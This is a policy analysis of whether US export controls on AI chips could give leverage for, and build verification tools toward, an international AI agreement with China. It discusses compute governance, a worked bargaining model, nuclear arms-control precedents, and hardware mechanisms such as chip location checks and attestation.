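# Export controls on AI chips as a first step toward verifiable international agreements

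## What the advocates claim, and why they start from chips

Export controls on AI chips are national rules that restrict foreign sales of the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, mainly to hold back a rival's AI capabilities, especially military ones. Some researchers who favour compute governance, the use of chips to steer AI, have suggested that these rules, or the tools for enforcing them, could later support an international agreement in which each side can check what the other is doing.

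Advocates make two claims. The first is that a state that controls the supply of chips has leverage, because it can make life without an agreement worse for a rival or offer chips in return for a signature. The second is that enforcing chip controls well requires much of the same infrastructure that treaty inspectors would need, including records of who holds chips, ways to check where they are, and perhaps chips that can report on their own use. Either claim could be true without the other, since a state could have leverage but no way to verify a deal, or the reverse.

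Governments that want binding limits on AI could seek a treaty first and then write national law to carry it out, or they could start with laws that one country and a few allies can adopt on their own and negotiate later. Starting with export controls is attractive because, unlike a treaty, they don't require a rival's consent.

Much of the writing comes from a small group of people connected to three American policy research organisations: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Institute for Progress (IFP) and RAND. IFP lists Tim Fist as its director of emerging technology policy, and he is also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Lennart Heim, now an independent researcher in Washington, until recently led RAND's team on compute, the computing power that AI systems use.

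An export control either forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules for AI chips. The rules cover chips above set performance levels, vary by destination and buyer, and change often. A November 2026 rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers warrant more safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, 2026). The controls are weak after the sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, 2024) points out that neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip once it has left the country. Because officials cannot tell harmless users from dangerous ones, they restrict whole countries. BIS also has little money for this work, and IAPS's *Near-Term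 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes its technology as outdated.

Verification means checking that a party does what it agreed to do, without taking its word for it. Suppose two rival states agree to test every powerful model for its usefulness to weapons-makers before releasing it widely. A state that tests honestly loses time, and it also falls behind if its rival only pretends to test. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue from cases like this that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can confirm that others are doing the same. They say inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared AI chips did what the state reported and that it has no undeclared compute, whether in a hidden data centre or in a large, scattered collection of chips.

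### The case for governing AI through its hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for starting from chips. Its nineteen authors came from universities, non-profit groups and industry, and several worked at OpenAI. They begin with the inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, plus the human talent that combines them. Of these, compute had grown most visibly. By the authors' count, the amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months and risen by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

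The authors argue that, besides its importance, compute has four properties that make it feasible to regulate. First, it is detectable. Large-scale training took tens of thousands of chips in buildings as big as several football fields, and a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips drew more than 25 megawatts. Second, it is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut others off from it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are not excludable once published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Third, compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and state their performance in operations per second. Fourth, its supply chain is concentrated. When the authors wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority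 of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

The authors rated each input as high, medium or low on all four properties. Only compute scored high on any property, and it scored high on all four. Data scored low on detectability and supply concentration, and medium on the other two. Algorithms scored low on detectability and excludability, and medium on the rest. Talent scored low on quantifiability and medium on the rest.

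These ratings are judgements, and the market figures behind them date from early 2024 or earlier. Concentration is the property most open to change, as the authors noted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market.

Advocates also favor controls earlier in AI development because finished models are hard to detect. Someone can run a single copy on modest hardware, steal it, or post it online, so rules that apply only when a model is in use will miss many of the uses that matter. Rules on large-scale training have fewer and larger targets.

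Chips give the inspectors of an AI treaty something to count. This is the best available reply to an objection from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, cited by Sastry and colleagues. Kissinger and Allison argued in 2023 that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because they were physical objects and therefore countable, whereas AI is digital and its advances happen in people's heads. It is harder to learn from a count what people are doing with the chips. Satellite images can find most large data centres, but they cannot show which models run inside, and most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware.

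The four properties support three governance capacities that Sastry and colleagues describe. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence who builds what by changing who has compute. Enforcement is the ability to prevent rule violations or respond to them. Export controls on China are a kind of allocation that Sastry and colleagues call "negative redistribution". They discuss such controls without endorsing them, and list worse geopolitical tension among the drawbacks.

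The argument that chip controls could help lead to treaties is mostly about visibility. The authors write that arms control and non-proliferation agreements often depend on states being able to show that they comply, and that agreements become more feasible the better states can do this. They also cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure in Washington for a larger American programme. Large investments in compute might create similar suspicion if outsiders cannot see their purpose. Greater transparency should usually reduce that suspicion, though the authors cite work suggesting that in certain cases it could speed up a race.

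Their most concrete proposal is an international chip registry. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would have to report each transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip, and a ledger would record who held it. Auditors could then spot diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow, and assign liability for it. Each chip would need a physical identifier that is hard to forge, and the authors leave open how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. They doubt that anyone could build a factory to make unregistered "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art, but this assumes that the supply chain stays concentrated. The registry fits the infrastructure claim better than anything else in the paper, since export officials looking for smuggled chips and treaty inspectors looking for undeclared ones could use the same ledger.

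A registry is also among the proposals that most worry its own proponents. Before any government commits to one, they write, it should ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information and whose privacy the tracking would invade. A regulator who gathers data on every large user of compute becomes a prime target for spies, and a leak could help a competitor catch up, defeating the purpose of the reporting. Tools that let an authority switch chips off remotely could also be abused by an attacker or by the authority itself. The underlying worry is that central control over a resource on which economies increasingly depend could concentrate power and entrench whoever holds it. The proponents therefore want controls to exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing, include legal safeguards, and be reviewed at least once a year. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*,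 a shorter summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, warns that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study and that signing the paper did not mean endorsing every statement in it. It adds that it is healthy for readers to be suspicious of a paper with OpenAI staff among its authors.

### What each advocate says about order

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, gives the clearest statement of a sequence. The claims described above do not amount to saying that export controls should come first and treaties later. The paper proposes on-chip mechanisms, which are security features in the hardware that can report on a chip's use or limit it. It describes enforcing export controls as the promising near-term application and places enforcing future international agreements under "later applications", where a trustworthy way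 of checking claims could widen the range of agreements open to negotiators. For example, a developer could prove that it had reported every training run above an agreed size.

According to the CNAS report, only a few allied countries house the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could ensure that every such chip carried the features. A government could require the features now, for reasons of its own, without using them immediately, and they would be in place if the need for an agreement became urgent. The report estimates that the engineering would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and adds that someone would also have to track who owns the chips and inspect them for tampering where required.

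The immediate motive remains American security and commerce. Aarne, Fist and Withers want tools that would let officials target particular users, because broad controls hurt US chip firms and push foreign buyers towards suppliers outside American reach. The later CNAS working paper by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri has the same order of priorities. Its list of benefits starts with detecting smuggling into China and includes verifying "future international agreements" further down, in the same item as enforcing existing domestic rules.

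Baker and colleagues, a group of five that includes Heim and two others from RAND, examine how states could verify an agreement and describe six largely independent layers of checking, from chip features to whistleblowers. They cite export controls as an example of what governments resort to when they cannot verify. The United States restricts sales of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If officials could verify how buyers used exported chips, the group suggests, companies might sell more of them while the security aims behind the bans were still met. This is almost the opposite of the "first step" argument, because verification would replace some of the controls rather than grow out of them. The two views are compatible if export enforcement funds the early tools, but Baker and colleagues also name routes to verification that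 need no export rule, such as philanthropic or government research money, pilot programmes and voluntary commitments by companies.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, proposes making the strictness of export restrictions depend on a chip's security features. In many countries, the rules in force when Burga wrote let each firm import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. For destinations that BIS trusts less, Burga would cut that limit to 200 and let firms go up to the old limit only with chips that BIS had certified as secure, for instance because they allow a rough check of their location. This would give chip makers a commercial reason to build such features, at no cost to the government. The precedent is a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard,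 which the large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet.

Burga's stated reasons for the proposal are national security, less smuggling and the competitiveness of American firms. They do not include treaties. The proposal rules out exporting even certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the safeguards. That exclusion makes sense for export policy, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use conditional controls as a rehearsal for an agreement with China, since a treaty would have to rely on checks that work on chips in Chinese hands. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from CNAS, had been a little more flexible. It proposed several rewards for firms that built in the features, including an easier licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China.

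Heim wrote or co-wrote several of these works, but they do not show that Heim holds the whole argument. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) make the case for visibility, allocation and enforcement to a general policy audience, but do not mention controls as a step towards a treaty. Heim's writing on chip sales to China argues from competition. According to CNAS's summary, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, by Janet Egan and Heim, argues that outright sales reduce the American lead for little benefit.

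CNAS makes the infrastructure half of the argument, treating a treaty as a secondary use for tools it wants for export enforcement. Heim and the other RAND authors explain why a treaty would need such tools, but they don't ask that export controls come first. Burga defends a form of the controls on other grounds. None of the CNAS and RAND summaries, Burga's proposal, or the article by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield mentions leverage over a treaty. It is safer to treat the full "first step" argument as a composite than as the stated view of any of them.

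Sastry and colleagues come closest to the leverage half of the argument when they discuss a "compute reserve", a body run by one or more governments that would buy most advanced chips and release them at a chosen pace. They suggest that states might have a reason to join if the reserve were the main or only source of such chips. That would be an inducement, but it would come from a speculative institution, not from the American controls. They also warn that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without the United States, which over time would leave less to bargain with. The idea of trading the controls is current in Washington for other reasons. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as facing a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. The "first step" argument depends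 on some of both, because enforcement must be strict enough to build the tools and the United States must be willing to give ground on the controls once an agreement is within reach.

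## The bargaining argument: whether export controls give leverage for an agreement

A state will accept limits on its own AI only if it expects to do worse without them. The bargaining argument is that US export controls give China this expectation. If China refuses an agreement, the race continues, and China is less likely to win it with fewer advanced chips. Lifting the controls before talks began would make refusing more attractive and leave American negotiators with less to trade. On this argument, the US should therefore keep the controls and ease them only as part of a deal.

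Peter Wildeford, who works on export control policy, made this argument in 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Another user had welcomed the recent loosening of the controls, arguing that a joint pause in AI development would need trust between the United States and China. Wildeford replied that China would agree to a pause only if its alternative was "a race they're losing". He argued that if the United States equalised access to compute first, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to stop. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib similarly conclude in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual deal on the pace of AI.

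Withholding chips as a threat and offering them as a reward can conflict, because chips that China receives for signing improve its position if the agreement later collapses. Chris McGuire, who handled China technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, described a related problem in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He said a government can stop exporting chips, but the effect would lag by a few years. Access to American cloud services would be easier to withdraw, he said, because the provider could switch it off, at least if it knew which accounts were Chinese.

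A reward also has to be something the other side wants. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that China does not want the chips now on offer. McGuire points out that Chinese AI companies keep saying they are short of compute. Both could be right, because a government building its own chip industry may discourage purchases that its companies want to make.

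### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that winning the AI race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing, and that the danger of racing reduces each side's payoff by 30, whoever wins. If China wins with probability p, racing is worth 100p − 30 to China and 100(1 − p) − 30 to the United States. A deal would instead give China a share s and the United States 100 − s, but the fear that the other side will cheat lowers the deal's value to each of them by c.

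China prefers the deal if s − c is at least 100p − 30. The United States prefers it if 100 − s − c is at least 70 − 100p. Both therefore accept the deal when s is between 100p − 30 + c and 100p + 30 − c.

| China's chance of winning (p) | Cost of fearing cheating (c) | Shares for China that both accept | Is an equal split possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 to 70 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 to 50 | Only just |
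| 0.1 | 0 | −20 to 40 | No |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 to 50 | Only just |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 to 30 | No |

The bargaining range is 60 − 2c wide whatever the value of p, so controls that lower p move the range in America's favour without widening it. Verification widens it because each side has less to fear from cheating. If c rises above 30, no deal is possible, however much leverage Washington has.

A negative share means that China would pay to avoid the race. If no such payment is possible, the range of possible deals has to start at zero, and more leverage eventually shrinks it. With c at zero, this happens once p falls below 0.3. Tighter controls then remove the deals most generous to China and add none at the other end.

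Rewards work differently because they can widen the bargaining range. If China gains 15 from receiving chips and the United States loses 5 by giving them up, the range grows by 10. If the United States loses as much as China gains, the width of the range doesn't change, and the chips are only another way of dividing the same total.

Both sides gain from an agreement only because it avoids the danger of the race. If Beijing's estimate of that danger rose from 5 to 30, the smallest share it would accept would fall by 25, and the range of shares acceptable to both sides would widen. The controls lower Beijing's smallest acceptable share by 20, by cutting p from 0.4 to 0.2. Beijing rejected a slowdown in September 2026, but Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think its position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their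 own models.

The example assumes that both governments agree on p. If each thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning, China would demand at least 60 and the United States would offer at most 40, so they would race even if neither feared cheating. Export controls could cause this kind of disagreement if Washington believed they were working and Beijing believed it had found ways around them.

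The model also has only two players, although the controls depend on allies that make chips and chipmaking machines. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the allied regime will last only if Washington offsets its uneven economic costs to those allies. China also has leverage, and has responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. There may also be no single winner. Mallaby doubts that the first country to build self-improving AI would automatically win, because companies and armies take a long time to adopt AI.

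### Whether the controls destroy trust

The forum user whom Wildeford answered accepts that controls add to America's leverage, but thinks it already has plenty. The user argues that a deal also needs trust, which is scarcer, so a policy that adds leverage but reduces trust moves the two countries further from an agreement. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports a similar complaint from Chinese commentators, who say that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants cooperation and containment at the same time.

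In the example, lost trust raises c. Suppose controls cut p from 0.4 to 0.2 but raise c from 5 to 20. The range of possible deals then shrinks from 15–65 to 10–30. The United States could expect better terms from any deal it got, but far fewer deals would be possible, and an equal split would no longer be one of them.

Wildeford replies that the diplomatic damage is already done. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and China would not forgive everything if the restrictions ended. In his view, easing the controls would therefore give up the advantage without recovering the trust. The other user answered that easing could help even if trust didn't fully return, since ending a hostile act does less harm than continuing it. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much trust Washington would regain or whether that would be worth the lost leverage.

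The controls haven't prevented every agreement. In November 2024, two years after they began, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes this agreement as its starting point. But the agreement limited neither country's AI industry and provided no inspections, so it is weak evidence about whether the two countries could agree on something that required concessions.

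Some of the distrust also predates the chip controls. McGuire told Mallaby that Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. If McGuire is right, lifting the controls would remove only part of the distrust, and a treaty would need strong verification with or without them.

### Equal limits and the nuclear precedent

A larger American lead may also make Washington less willing to accept equal limits. In the example, when p is 0.1, racing is worth 60 to the United States and an equal split is worth only 50. Goldstein and Salib think that China will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place. If that means a share of at least 50, a deal requires p to be at least 0.2 + c/100, and controls that push p below that level would prevent one. Washington would accept a larger Chinese share if it took the danger more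 seriously. If it put its own cost of racing at 50 instead of 30, it would accept a Chinese share of up to 60 even with p at 0.1.

Another post on the same forum suggests the Cold War shows the problem, because the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The history supports this in part. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan and offered to give up its weapons once inspections were working, but the Soviet Union refused. The first agreement to cap the two countries' long-range missile forces, SALT I, came in 1972, when they were about level.

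The United States and the Soviet Union signed some arms control treaties before they reached nuclear parity. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads, but the two countries still agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restricted countries that did not have the bomb. Parity seems to have mattered most when the superpowers were limiting their own arsenals, and a US–China limit on frontier AI would likewise restrict both countries' own capabilities.

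States have also sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The United States could have outbuilt Japan, and that leverage produced the deal. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty because it was no longer willing to accept a lower limit.

The best precedent for the bargaining argument is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new American missiles in Europe, and it paired this threat with an offer to negotiate limits on such weapons. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but it came back and signed a treaty in 1987 under which it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A change of leadership in Moscow also contributed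 a lot to this outcome, so the missile deployment does not fully explain it.

McGuire and Mallaby both draw on nuclear non-proliferation. Mallaby proposes that the United States and China jointly supply AI to other countries in return for limits on powerful models that anyone can download, much as countries that gave up nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear power. Mallaby thinks treating China as the enemy made that kind of cooperation harder. McGuire answers that rivals can cooperate on shared dangers "while in fierce competition", and that Washington need not give China its best technology to secure that cooperation. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. McGuire says Americans and Russians quietly cooperated during the Cold War on permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

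These cases suggest that chip controls need not rule out an agreement, such as one to keep AI from terrorists. They are weaker evidence that controls would bring about an agreement, because the weapon locks appealed to both sides without any bargaining.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Belfield's description of the chip controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". But unlike members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, who signed it and got something in return, China has not agreed to the chip controls or received anything for them.

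### Controls meant for denial

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed chip controls to trade them for limits on AI. McGuire says that Biden's officials considered managing the technology jointly with China but rejected the idea because they thought they could secure a lasting American advantage and didn't expect China to cooperate in good faith. They wanted as large a lead as possible. This fits the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1958 definition of export controls, cited in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), as a way to reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the cost.

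A government can still trade away controls it built for another purpose, and the Trump administration has done so, though for minerals and money rather than an agreement on AI. In October 2025 it suspended a rule covering the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing paused its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). Two months earlier, the administration had let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026).

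The original motive for the controls matters because China has to believe they would end if it signed an agreement. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to keep them. The forum user who debated Wildeford proposed offering China an international framework first and openly tying the controls to its refusal, as Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. The chip controls are not tied to an offer in this way, as NATO's missile decision was.

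### How long the advantage lasts

Export controls give the United States less leverage as China comes to depend less on American chips. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that the controls often unintentionally strengthen China's self-reliance and research. They also read the security exception in world trade law narrowly, so that it would not cover commercial or dual-use chips. If this reading is right, Beijing might see an American offer to lift the controls as an offer to stop breaking the rules, and so see little reason to make concessions in return.

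The usual objection to the bargaining argument is that China would build its own chips anyway. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing knows Washington could cut it off at any time, so a temporary easing won't change its plans. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, likewise find that renewed American sales do not appear to have altered China's push for domestic technology. Wildeford accepts that China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but thinks it much less likely before then. On that timeline, the United States could lose its leverage after 2035, so it gains by settling early, while China gains by stalling if it expects its chances to improve.

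Chatham House questions whether having fewer chips greatly lowers a country's chance of winning, p. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive model through better memory management and synthetic data, and argues that spreading AI through the economy now matters as well as building the best model. It would add controls on cloud access and on the use of finished models. It is arguing against relying on chip controls alone to slow China, and it does not examine a treaty. But if it is right, the controls lower p by less than a count of chips would suggest.

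### If no agreement comes

Another participant in the forum exchange defended the controls but doubted that they do much to raise or lower the odds of a deal. The participant thought they matter mainly if there is no deal, because a longer American lead could give US developers time to spend on safety, and AI built in the United States might be safer or reflect better values. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has similarly argued that democracies need to lead in order to shape the rules.

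In the worked example, cutting p from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the value of racing for the United States by 20, even without a treaty. Anyone who thinks an agreement is unlikely therefore has a reason to keep the controls, provided that American companies would use the extra time for safety. The same gain also gives Washington a reason to ask for more before it signs an agreement.

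## Technical studies: whether tools built for export enforcement could verify an agreement

Even if export controls gave Washington no leverage, the tools for enforcing them could still help a treaty, because verification widens the range of deals that both sides would accept. But export officials and treaty inspectors need to know different things. An official might ask whether chips sold to a Malaysian firm have ended up in China, while an inspector would ask whether a data centre has trained a model that the agreement forbids, even if all its chips are where they should be.

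### Four tools, from a chip's location to its work

Location verification, a check that a chip is where its owner says it is, is the least ambitious tool and the closest to ready. In the version based on signal delay, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A 10 ms round trip allows at most 5 ms each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to answer. An inspector who does not want to assume that the signal travels through fibre can use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

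How useful this is depends on geography. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 ms isn't in either place. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a 10 ms reply to a server there wouldn't show which side of the border the chip was on. Adding servers narrows the chip's possible location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years. Even a good network can't show what the chip is doing.

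The timing check relies on a secret key inside the chip, so it helps to know whether anyone has tampered with the hardware. A chip is tamper-evident if attempts to tamper with it leave permanent marks. CNAS considered this good enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Where they can't, the chip has to withstand tampering, which is much harder to guarantee.

An operating licence also makes it possible to stop a chip. CNAS proposed a security module that would let the chip run only with a current digital key from the manufacturer or a regulator. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would amount to about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

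Nvidia objects to the whole idea, and said in August 2025 that kill switches would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). CNAS had already argued that licences need no secret monitoring or back doors. That addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the risk of attack. Sastry and colleagues also raised that risk.

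The most ambitious tool is an attested report, a record of a chip's computations, signed so that others can verify it. It would rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. A developer could use the report to prove how much computation a training run took, or which data went into it, without handing over the model. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari thinks they would be the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. The H100's sealed environment worked only for jobs on a single chip, but frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would remove that limit.

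### What Nvidia has built since 2024

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years, which would put its arrival between mid-2025 and January 2028. Most of the visible progress so far is in software that uses features the chips already had. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured either of the two leading designs for metering a chip's work, or tested them against physical attack.

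In late 2025, Nvidia was privately showing customers how its Fleet Intelligence software could estimate which country a chip was in from the time the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed, which cited Reuters. Nvidia described the service as optional and read-only, and stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. It made the software generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

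According to Nvidia, the service uses a program on the customer's machine to collect measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. It does not show whether the chip was used to train a weapons model or to recommend films. The software also collects data on power and utilisation, but these are at best hints about what the chip was used for.

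On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service covered more than 100,000 chips, around half a percent of the frontier AI chips worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that put the worldwide total at 20.2 million.

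There is less doubt now that wider tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the tracking in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since said Nvidia's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do it.

### What a treaty would have to check

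Baker and colleagues started with what a treaty would require rather than what chips can do. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They required the checks to keep models, data and code confidential and to work against a state determined to cheat.

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips did what their owner reported and that the resulting models meet the rules' requirements, such as an acceptable score on a weapons test. To rule out undeclared compute, they would account for all the work done in known data centres and search for hidden ones. Each of the group's six layers of checks could in principle do all of this on its own.

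| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their activity | A state may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
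| Analog sensors | Inspectors measure power use and similar signals, and rerun parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
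| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the three technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Export enforcement is mainly developing the first layer. It may also help the sixth, since investigators who trace smuggled chips learn where hidden ones might be.

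*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, puts less weight on new chip features. Advanced chips are so complex, and their makers so secretive, that a rival could hardly rule out a hidden function, and inspecting a finished chip's full structure destroys it. The report instead favours putting simpler, purpose-built devices into data centres, for example in the networking equipment. Older factories could make these devices, perhaps with both governments watching. Design and first deployment might take only months, while new chip features would need several years to spread.

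The devices would work with a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard jointly. While a developer trains a model, the devices produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be checked against the data without revealing them. The developer then sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the other side's secret tests and release only the results, so the other side learns whether the model broke the rules without seeing the model. A second version would produce the commitments with the confidential computing features that some chips already have.

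Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible, even assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Baker and colleagues are about as hopeful, but they think a full programme of whistleblowing or interviews might verify compliance by itself, while Harack's group would not let an agreement rest on it. Their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they look, because Miles Brundage worked on both reports and Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report, contributed to the Oxford one.

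Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they were and which kinds of agreement they would suit. Most of those that are ready, such as cloud billing records and export controls themselves, serve domestic regulation or enforcement by one state. Those a multilateral treaty needs most, including chips that meter their own work and proofs of how a developer trained a model, still require research. The main exception is physical inspection, which could start now. Ansari expects the missing mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread, but the concentration of chipmaking that lets governments impose them could erode between about 2032 and 2036.

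Ansari proposes starting with domestic rules, then moving to bilateral enforcement with export controls and location tracking, and then to a treaty. This order is close to the "first step" argument, but the treaty stage needs several mechanisms that the earlier stages do not produce. Koopmanschap and Barten found a similar pattern when they compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include a registry of chips and their locations, seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification features in chips, and only three include export controls on AI chips.

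### What carries over

Location checks built for export enforcement also help with the search for undeclared compute. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Each chip that export officials record today is one fewer for inspectors to find later. This is the best technical argument for starting early, because a government cannot easily reconstruct the records after the chips have changed hands. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would stay unaccounted for even after more work.

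Location checks do very little to verify declared compute because they cannot show what a data centre is running. Nobody proposes to rely on them alone. Inspectors can use an address to decide where to install network taps and sensors, and whom to interview. But the harder part of verification then depends on the taps and sensors, which export enforcement has not funded.

Tamper-evident hardware may be more useful to a treaty than to export officials. American inspectors can't visit a smuggled chip to check its casing for marks of tampering, but treaty inspectors could look for them on regular visits. Ansari recommends a tamper-evident standard, similar to the one international nuclear inspectors use, because even a state with an advanced laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is a greater danger, since every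 chip in a production run would have it.

That danger is also why China might reject attestation that depends on American hardware. BIS can accept a pass from Nvidia's server because it can hold Nvidia to account under American law, which Beijing cannot do. According to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), Chinese regulators have reportedly asked Nvidia whether its location software could serve as a monitoring tool, and Nvidia denied that it had any hidden access. Washington would have the same doubts about a pass from Huawei. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so outsiders can see what it collects, but the company still controls the certificates and the checking server.

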